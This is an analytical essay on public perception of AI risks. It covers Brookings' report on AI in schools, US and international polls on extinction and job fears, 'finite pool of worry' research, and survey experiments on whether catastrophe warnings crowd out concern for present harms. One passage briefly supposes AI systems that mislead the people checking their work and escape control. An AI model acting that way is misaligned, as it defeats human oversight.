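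Other classifications of AI risk give the decline of thinking much less attention. The Indian classification *Astra*, for example, left it out for lack of evidence. Brookings put it at the centre of its report after talking to people who said they could already see it. *Astra*'s approach could miss a harm until it is well established. Brookings could be treating a widespread worry as a proven harm, but that is probably the less harmful mistake when the damage builds up slowly and may be hard to reverse, provided that schools respond with easy precautions such as having students write first drafts in class.

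The task force also had a long-term reason for urgency. Burns and colleagues say the aim was to act before early habits and rules for AI in schools became fixed. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the same path-dependence argument about AI policy in general. Phones illustrate the problem, since taking them away from students who already own them is much harder than setting limits at the start would have been.

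An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that AI's catastrophic risk is "cognitive surrender", a weakening of people's thinking, rather than rogue machines. Many students put up with years of study because they expect knowledge and skill to benefit them later. If AI makes both less scarce, students lose part of that benefit and may also lose the sense of identity that comes from mastering something difficult.

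The essay identifies a serious danger, but people don't have to choose between addressing it and preventing loss of control over AI. The two dangers could make each other worse. Controlling advanced AI will require people who can check a model's work and notice when it misleads them. If schools produce fewer such people, loss of control becomes harder to prevent. This would be an example of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk and, like her scenario, is still a hypothesis.

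Some work on universities has explicitly considered both near-term and later effects. For *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, participants chose 14 high-priority issues that could have a substantial impact within five years or later, and examined how one issue might cause another. A similar exercise for schools could examine, for example, whether students' dependence on AI today would leave employers with too few people able to supervise it in 2040. Brookings came close to this when it set out to identify "second-order" effects, the consequences of the first consequences.

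### What schools teach about AI

One of the 12 recommendations is to teach students, teachers, parents and education leaders AI literacy, which Brookings defines as an understanding of AI's capabilities, limitations and implications. That definition could cover a lesson on how a chatbot invents facts or one on why some researchers fear losing control of future systems. Which of these a student gets depends on the curriculum and the teacher.

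Many countries were slow to give teachers guidance on AI. Brookings's 2024 essay cited figures, then about three years old, from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Only seven countries had AI frameworks or programmes for teachers, and only 22 had frameworks that set out what students should know about AI. The essay also recommended a toolkit from the organisation TeachAI, whose seven principles include keeping humans in charge of decisions. In a school, that might mean a teacher rather than a program decides whether a pupil has cheated. The same principle appears in debates about advanced AI, where the decisions could be far more dangerous.

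By December 2025, 31 American states had published guidance or policies on AI in schools. According to Brookings, these often focus on online safety, data privacy and academic integrity. Schools can do something about all three. A principal can refuse to buy software that sells students' data, but has no say in whether OpenAI trains a more powerful model.

Educators might therefore concentrate on present harms because those are the ones their jobs let them address, even if they worry just as much about the long term. A school nurse who spends her time on asthma and nut allergies, for example, may still worry about pandemics. This is different from reverse crowding-out, in which concern about present harms reduces concern about long-term dangers.

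Training teachers to use AI is also different from preparing them to discuss its dangers. Armand Doucet, who advises the government of New Brunswick in Canada on AI in education, told Brookings that teachers need support that goes "way beyond training on using particular tools". A teacher who is good at making worksheets with ChatGPT may still not know how to answer a pupil who asks whether AI will take her job or kill everyone.

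In an internal Brookings survey that fitzyhistory describes, only 3 per cent of 303 teachers in the United States and India said they did not use AI. About a third said they regularly integrated it into their work, and 17 per cent said they trained or supported colleagues in using it. The sample is small and covers only two countries, so it can't show how common AI use is among teachers worldwide. But the survey suggests that many of the teachers who worry about AI know it from their own work.

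Surveys of young people also show widespread use, but they ask about it in different ways. Burns and colleagues collected these results:

| Country | Age group | What the survey measured | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9–17 | Has used ChatGPT | 58% | 2024 |
| South Korea | 13–19 | Has used ChatGPT | 95% | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | Has used a generative AI tool in any capacity | 94% | 2025 |
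| United Kingdom | 13–18 | Has used generative AI | 67% | 2025 |
| United States | 13–17 | Has used generative AI in personal life | 91% | 2025 |
| Singapore | 13–17 | Uses generative AI at least once a week | 80% | 2024 |
| Taiwan | Junior and senior high school | Uses AI at least once a week | 58% | 2025 |

The Argentine and Taiwanese figures are identical but measure different things. A student who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 would count as a user in Argentina's survey but not in Taiwan's. Argentina's survey also included nine-year-olds, who may have had less chance to try it. None of these questions covered what students thought could go wrong, so students in a country with a high figure could be mostly enthusiastic, or mostly worried but feel they can't stop.

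Much of this use happens where teachers can't see it. A member of the project's steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." Even if a school bans chatbots from its classrooms, its pupils can spend the evening talking to one. Brookings therefore also wants families to get help managing AI at home, where a parent may be the only adult who can ask what the child and the chatbot have been discussing.

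## What the public says it fears, and how the question shapes the answer

Brookings asked teachers and parents about children's education, so it heard mostly about children. Pollsters ask the general public about AI as a whole, usually with a fixed set of answers, and small differences between questions can change the results a great deal. In September 2026 one American pollster reported that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Three weeks later another reported that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in that time.

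### What Americans said in 2026

The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The figure combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In their own daily lives, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 per cent expected the opposite.

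Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults online about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll, for the news organisation Politico, ran on 13–15 September, while AI executives were calling for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate, 63 per cent in all. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, so the suspicion that Calo, Hanna and Bender expressed is a minority view among the public.

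A mid-September CBS News poll found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, yet many also wanted development to slow down.

In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

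The lower extinction figure comes from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked people to rate several dangers separately. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published on 21 October, reports that 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 per cent that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction came last, at 33 per cent. The poll covered more than 2,500 people, and "high risk" includes answers of "very high", according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

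### Concern and probability

How concerned people are about an outcome depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely they think it is, and few outcomes are worse than extinction. Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to express concern, because something that "could potentially" happen need not be probable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 could honestly say that he is very concerned, but he probably wouldn't tell ABC's pollsters that the risk is high.

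YouGov's regular question has the same ambiguity. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Some respondents may have interpreted this as asking how likely they thought that outcome was, and others as asking how much the idea disturbed them.

The magazine *The Argument* asked more directly about probability. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Placed side by side, the polls disagree less than their headlines suggest:

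| Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| The Express Tribune, September | Almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of extinction | 33% |
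| Jain, May–June | Extinction is likely | 27% |

On each question, between about a quarter and two-fifths of Americans gave a strong answer. The totals above 60 per cent include milder answers too. The groups are not necessarily made up of the same people in each poll, and *The Argument* did its interviews before the July breach at Hugging Face. Still, "about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third are somewhat worried" is a better summary than any single headline.

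Differences between the parties also vary with the question. Among 2024 presidential voters, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was wider when ABC's pollsters asked about a high risk of extinction, with figures of 40 per cent for Democrats and 24 per cent for Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, though that question wasn't limited to extinction.

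Most of these questions give no date either. An older YouGov poll found that 51 per cent of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next thousand years. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 900 years could say extinction is likely and still feel no urgency.

Even people who think extinction is likely seldom treat AI as a leading political issue. Only 6 per cent of voters in *The Argument*'s poll put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and included AI.

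The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, though. A voter who can't afford the rent may care about AI but not pick it as one of two issues, and another may doubt that voting would help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

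### One question or a list

Pollsters can get quite different results when they ask about concern over AI. In late March 2026, 80 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose any number of feelings about AI from a list. Only 47 per cent chose "concerned", while 54 per cent chose "cautious". In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

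Each format classifies a mildly worried person differently. Suppose a woman likes using a chatbot but is uneasy about where AI is going. She would count as "somewhat concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. On YouGov's list she might choose only "cautious" and "curious", and she might tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited. She would then count as concerned in only one of the three polls, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

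A list of dangers also encourages people to compare them. ABC's respondents rated extinction alongside hacking, which had been in the news for months, and job losses, which many people find easy to imagine. YouGov got a similar result when it asked about technology in general. Over 80 per cent were concerned about its effects on misinformation and on privacy, and 79 per cent about its effects on children's development, but only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. People may rate extinction lower because they are comparing it with more familiar dangers, or they may reasonably think it is less likely.

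Pollsters also decide which fears go on the list. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which NORC conducted online with 1,221 adults on 7–21 April 2026, included questions specifically about AI for the first time. Fear that AI will harm politics came third, at 51.9 per cent, behind government corruption and a new world war. Fear that it will harm the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent. These fears could hardly have ranked in earlier years, when Chapman had not asked about them, but the Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* presented the result as AI's first appearance among Americans' ten greatest fears.

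Asking people to describe their fears in their own words would show what comes to mind without a prompt. It would probably produce fewer mentions of extinction than a direct question, because many people who call it a serious risk when a pollster raises it may rarely think about it otherwise. A fixed list of answers can also leave out reasons that matter. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local AI data centre whether electricity costs, water use or noise were part of their reason, and 72 per cent said yes to electricity costs, 64 per cent to water use and 41 per cent to noise. The list had no option for people who opposed the data centre because it might help create an uncontrollable AI system.

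When people have to pick a single answer, the result shows which worry is greater but not how great either one is. When Quinnipiac asked Americans about misuse and autonomous agents, 52 per cent chose misuse and 33 per cent chose AI acting alone, but more than 33 per cent may worry about AI acting alone. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned about survival. That share and the 52 per cent who chose misuse add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of the respondents must have been concerned about survival and chosen misuse. Misuse can also be a long-term danger, since a terrorist might use a future AI system to design a weapon that could kill billions.

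The Associated Press and NORC asked people to rate goals separately, and large majorities gave high ratings to worker protection and to human control. If 80 per cent rated each goal highly, at least 60 per cent must have rated both highly. So for most people, wanting the government to act on a present harm doesn't rule out wanting it to act on a long-term one. But ratings like these are easy to give, because nobody has to say which goal should get the money.

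The number of options also affects answers to policy questions. Public First asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce risks, or whether they should continue because of the benefits. The pause was chosen by 48 per cent, and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options in the same month, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many who chose a pause in the first poll might have preferred a slowdown if offered one.

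### Society's problem or one's own

Americans are more pessimistic about what AI will do to the country than about what it will do to them. When Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March, 70 per cent thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. But only 30 per cent of the 800 respondents with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

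Some of them may be too optimistic, but the two answers don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated 20 jobs in every 100, all 100 workers would be right to predict fewer jobs, and 80 would be right to expect to keep theirs. CBS News found a similar pattern in September. More workers thought AI would make their work easier than thought it would make it harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

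The same pattern appears in other polls. ABC's poll found that 57 per cent of Americans considered AI bad for society, but only 49 per cent considered it bad for them personally. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13 per cent thought it helps. For American job creation, the figures were 56 and 21 per cent. The gap between "hurts" and "helps" narrowed to 15 points for the national economy and 5 for people's daily lives. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but that people were split about its effect on their own lives.

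Pew's results are a partial exception. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively, and the same was true of its effect on society. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 40 per cent thought society would be worse off. Pew asked about AI's future effects, whereas ABC's pollsters asked people whether AI is good or bad for them. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot today may still fear AI's later effects.

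The same difference in tense may help explain why two polls differ on whether AI does more harm than good. Nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that it does, Semafor reported, while 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that it will in their daily lives.

### Mainly worried about jobs, or about survival

An editor could quote polls accurately to show either that Americans care mainly about jobs or that they care mainly about survival. In ABC's poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's results point the other way, with 73 per cent concerned about survival in September and only 30 per cent of workers concerned about their own jobs in March.

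But the editors would be using different standards. ABC's question about jobs covers the whole country, so people whose own jobs are secure can easily answer that the risk is high. Quinnipiac's question about jobs covers only the respondent's own job, and its question about survival counts people who are only mildly concerned about something that might happen.

Changing the question can even reverse the ranking of fears within one survey. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* describes a poll of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024. In it, 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, while 72 per cent were not concerned that it would cost them their jobs or cut their hours. At most 28 per cent, then, were worried about their own work, fewer than were worried about extinction. If the pollster had asked about jobs across the country,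 job losses would very likely have ranked above extinction.

### Whether one fear falls as another rises

Polls that ask the same question more than once offer a rough test of crowding-out. If warnings of catastrophe displaced present worries, people should have become less worried about jobs, the environment and daily life as the warnings spread. So far, the opposite has mostly happened:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
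|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own jobs obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |

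By September the last of these figures had fallen to 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The small drop could easily be chance, because the March poll alone had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

Worry about the environment grew too. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, an Associated Press poll in September found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about how AI will affect the environment, up from about half in 2025. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity also rose, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives with this worry stayed almost the same, at 45 and then 44 per cent. Liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, but they overlap,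 and if fear of extinction displaced other worries, the effect should be easiest to see among them.

These trends don't fit reverse crowding-out any better. Concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals, when it should have fallen if worry about jobs or data centres had distracted people from it.

An earlier set of polls does fit the distraction hypothesis. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, while fewer believed it would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. But slightly more people were also very concerned about particular effects of AI, which doesn't suggest that one fear had replaced the rest. Expecting AI to reduce jobs also isn't the same as worrying about it, and people may have heard reassuring news about their industry.

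The timing of the polls weakens the test. Pew did its latest interviews on 22–28 June 2026, before the July breach and the calls in September to slow AI down. Its figures on jobs can therefore show what happened as earlier warnings spread, but not what happened when the warnings were most prominent. Quinnipiac's question about daily life covers that later period, but the answers don't show which harms people had in mind. Someone whose worry shifted from prices to rogue agents would give the same answer both times.

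In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the Statement on AI Risk had just appeared. It has stayed near that level since, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026. Although the overall share has been steady, Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults has been rising.

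Figures from different pollsters are still harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, almost the same as the 64 per cent in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. But 16 per cent told Pew they were not sure, while the three answers in the October poll add up to 99 per cent. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly, so the two results may be less similar than they look and may not show that the breach changed nothing. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

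Even perfect trend data couldn't show what caused the changes. Companies may have cut jobs, electricity bills may have gone up, and many more people had used a chatbot by 2026. Any of these could have increased worry about present harms while warnings of extinction reduced it. For example, in a hypothetical town of 100 people where 50 worry about jobs, a warning about extinction could make 10 of them stop worrying about jobs while a factory closure makes 20 others start. A pollster would then find 60 worried people and might conclude that the warning hadn't displaced any worry about jobs. Measuring the warning's effect would require a survey experiment.

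Polls can show whether people who have one worry about AI tend to have others. A CBS News poll found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is consistent with worries accumulating, but people who are gloomy in general might also give gloomy answers to every question.

### Where other countries differ

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries how they felt about AI's growing presence in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 50 per cent in the United States, and only Italy matched it, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The lowest figures were 16 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in India.

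Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low figures, because a median of 14 per cent had heard nothing about AI. It is unlikely to explain South Korea's 16 per cent, since nearly all teenagers there had already used ChatGPT. That figure does not mean that South Koreans are enthusiastic, because it leaves out everyone who felt equally concerned and excited, and they could be numerous.

Some of the differences may also come from how Pew Research Center collected the answers. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) uses the centre's standing panel for Americans and its separate Global Attitudes Survey for people elsewhere. That probably wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one between the United States and South Korea, but it makes small differences between Americans and others unreliable.

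Fear of job losses is more widespread. In a Pew survey of 37 countries published in September 2026, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to add to it (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). This view was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, perhaps partly because rich countries have more of the office jobs that chatbots can already help with. The United States was the third most pessimistic country, at 71 per cent (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

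In Britain, worry grew around the time of the September warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings may have contributed, but the objections to inferring cause from American trends apply there too. Pew's international questions cover general concern and jobs, not human survival, so a South Korean who feels calm about AI in daily life, or an American who expects to keep her job, might still think AI could one day destroy humanity.

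## Whether warnings about one risk reduce worry about another

Americans' worries about different AI dangers have mostly grown together, but polls can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people less worried about their jobs than they would otherwise be. Psychologists who study climate change have spent decades on a similar question. Some early work suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear reduces an old one. In most later tests, a new threat took attention away from other threats but didn't make people think those threats were less serious.

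### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber helped develop this idea, which researchers call the "finite pool of worry". In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that worry moves people to protect themselves, and that global warming produced too little of it because its effects seemed distant and abstract. Campaigners could try to make those effects more vivid, but Weber warned that people who became more worried about the climate might become less worried about other dangers. She therefore argued that campaigners should decide which risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

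Her main evidence came from an experiment in which Argentine farmers planned a season's crops in two scenarios. In each one, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of their crops. Both scenarios posed the same decisions, but the second added a forecast of bad growing conditions. With the forecast, the farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although nothing political had changed.

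Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate. The correlations were −0.50 and −0.47, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. A fixed stock of worry could produce this pattern, but so could differences between farms. A farmer with good irrigation who sells abroad has more to fear from export taxes than from drought, while his neighbour may have more to fear from drought. Farmers could also infer from the forecast what mattered in the second scenario, so they may have rated politics lower because it seemed less relevant to the exercise.

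Weber described another limit, which she called the single action bias. Worried people often take one precaution against a danger and then stop, apparently because the first step relieves the worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray, for example, often stop looking and miss others. Farmers concerned about global warming changed how they grew their crops, how they priced them or what they asked of the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Stopping at one may sometimes be sensible, since a farmer who can store grain has less need of crop insurance.

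Nobody seems to have tested whether the single action bias applies to AI. If it does, a mother who blocks a chatbot on her daughter's phone might feel that she has dealt with AI and ignore a petition about advanced models. A survey that measured only how serious she considered each danger would not detect this.

### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much larger test of whether worry is finite. If it is, a disease that killed people's relatives and closed their workplaces should have made climate change seem less serious. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents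 and their families, the average fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change did fall, however. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" in the sample Evensen and colleagues collected fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020.

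Other events might have kept climate concern up while the pandemic pushed it down. Between the two surveys, young people held school strikes over the climate, and wildfires burned across Australia. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events could have offset the effect of something that touched people's lives as directly as COVID-19. They suggest instead that climate change had become a permanent worry for many Britons. If they are right, their result may not apply well to AI, which most people have had only a few years to worry about.

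Weber later helped test the idea in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

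An early poster about the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), went further. It drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to worry more about climate change, a pattern the poster called "worry begets worry". But something else, such as losing a job, could have raised both worries at once.

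Attention to climate change fell during the pandemic but worry about it did not, which is a little strange because attention affects worry. CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes a study in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, could make it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. Risks seemed less dangerous when people weren't thinking about them.

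The surveys may have hidden part of this effect, because asking people how serious climate change is directs their attention to it. A woman who hadn't thought about the climate since March could sincerely tell a pollster in June that it was a very serious threat. Her opinion would not have changed, but for three months it would have had little influence on what she read, discussed or gave money to.

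Unprompted writing offers some support for this suspicion. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But the climate tweets could also have been calmer because the most anxious people switched to tweeting about the virus, without anyone becoming less afraid of climate change.

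*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, and mentions research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. So it seems wrong that every new fear has to displace an old one, but quite likely that some emergencies make people stop thinking about other dangers for a while.

### When related worries rise together

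In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to readers who had defended the economist Daron Acemoglu. They had suggested that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Unlike COVID-19 and climate change, which have little to do with each other, biased software and uncontrollable software are both failures of AI. Alexander asked whether this connection should make concerns about them compete or reinforce each other.

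Alexander applied the same argument to other subjects and found that it sounded absurd. Nobody tells people to worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Someone angry about one will probably be readier to believe the other, so campaigners against either should be glad when the public hears about both. Nor does anyone tell people to worry about new COVID variants in poor countries instead of obstruction in Congress. Those two subjects are so unrelated that hardly anyone thinks of them as competing, even though newspaper space is limited.

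Some subjects might fall in a middle range, similar enough to compete but too different to help each other. Alexander therefore picked two pairs that closely resemble the dispute over AI, each with a large speculative danger and a smaller present one. He had never heard anyone say that people should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about patients dying of pneumonia today instead of the next pandemic.

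Alexander borrows two terms from economics, complements and substitutes. When people buy more of a good, they want more of its complements, as with printers and ink, and less of its substitutes, as with butter and margarine. Two closely related worries could be either, and he admits it is hard to tell which. But he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if near-term and long-term AI risk were almost the only pair of substitutes in public life.

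The argument is good evidence that people hold AI to an unusual standard, but weaker evidence about attention, because it depends on which arguments people are willing to make in public. Alexander himself suspects that campaigners tacitly agree not to attack one another's causes, and they might keep to that agreement even if their causes did compete. During the pandemic, people thought about the virus instead of the climate without anyone having to argue that they should. Alexander also thinks the complaint makes more sense for money than for attention when one funder has set aside a sum for a whole subject, though he doubts that this describes AI.

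The early results from Sisco and colleagues fit his model fairly well. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to terrorism and climate change fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment increased. However, the pandemic was making the economy and unemployment worse, so people had a good reason to discuss them in 2020 whether or not one worry reminds people of another. Finding out whether two AI worries are complements requires a survey experiment.

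### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024. They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part more than once. The researchers balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results.

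Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

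- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the first of these measures. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the capability question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they introduced separate questions for Study 2. Study 3 used all three measures and asked every participant to rate every statement, whereas participants in the earlier studies rated one of each kind.

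The headlines about existential risk changed how people judged that risk, raising its capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Study 3 also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rating rose by 0.31, but the evidence for that rise was weaker. These effects matter because headlines that didn't change people's fear of catastrophe would be unlikely to distract them from other risks.

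Even so, participants in Study 3 rated existential risks lower than immediate ones for both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since a catastrophe for humanity ought to be worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps many of them gave high scores to anything that sounded bad, in which case the impact question may not show how much worse they think a catastrophe would be.

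The distraction hypothesis depends on what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi report seven estimates:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change after headlines about existential risk | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
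| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if all 69 effects were zero, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by luck. The adjusted values allow for this, so a result can look significant in one column and not in the next.

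In six of the seven estimates, people who read about catastrophe rated present harms slightly higher. Only the increase in Study 1 is convincing after the adjustment, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust. Still, that increase is what we would expect if worrying about one AI risk made people worry more about others.

### How large a distraction the experiments could have missed

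The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference has no practical importance, and the result is not evidence of no effect. Taken alone, Study 2 suggests that people who have just read about the end of humanity consider discrimination or misinformation somewhat less significant.

In the same study, though, the perceived likelihood of immediate risks rose by 0.36 points, although the evidence for this was much weaker. Suppose someone would normally score a present harm at 6 for likelihood and 7 for impact, which multiply to 42. After both changes, the scores would be 6.36 and 6.58, which multiply to about 41.8. This is only a rough guide, because ratings aren't real probabilities or real amounts of harm. But it shows that a fall in perceived impact doesn't have to mean that people are less concerned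 overall. They may have rated the impact of bias lower only because they were comparing it with extinction.

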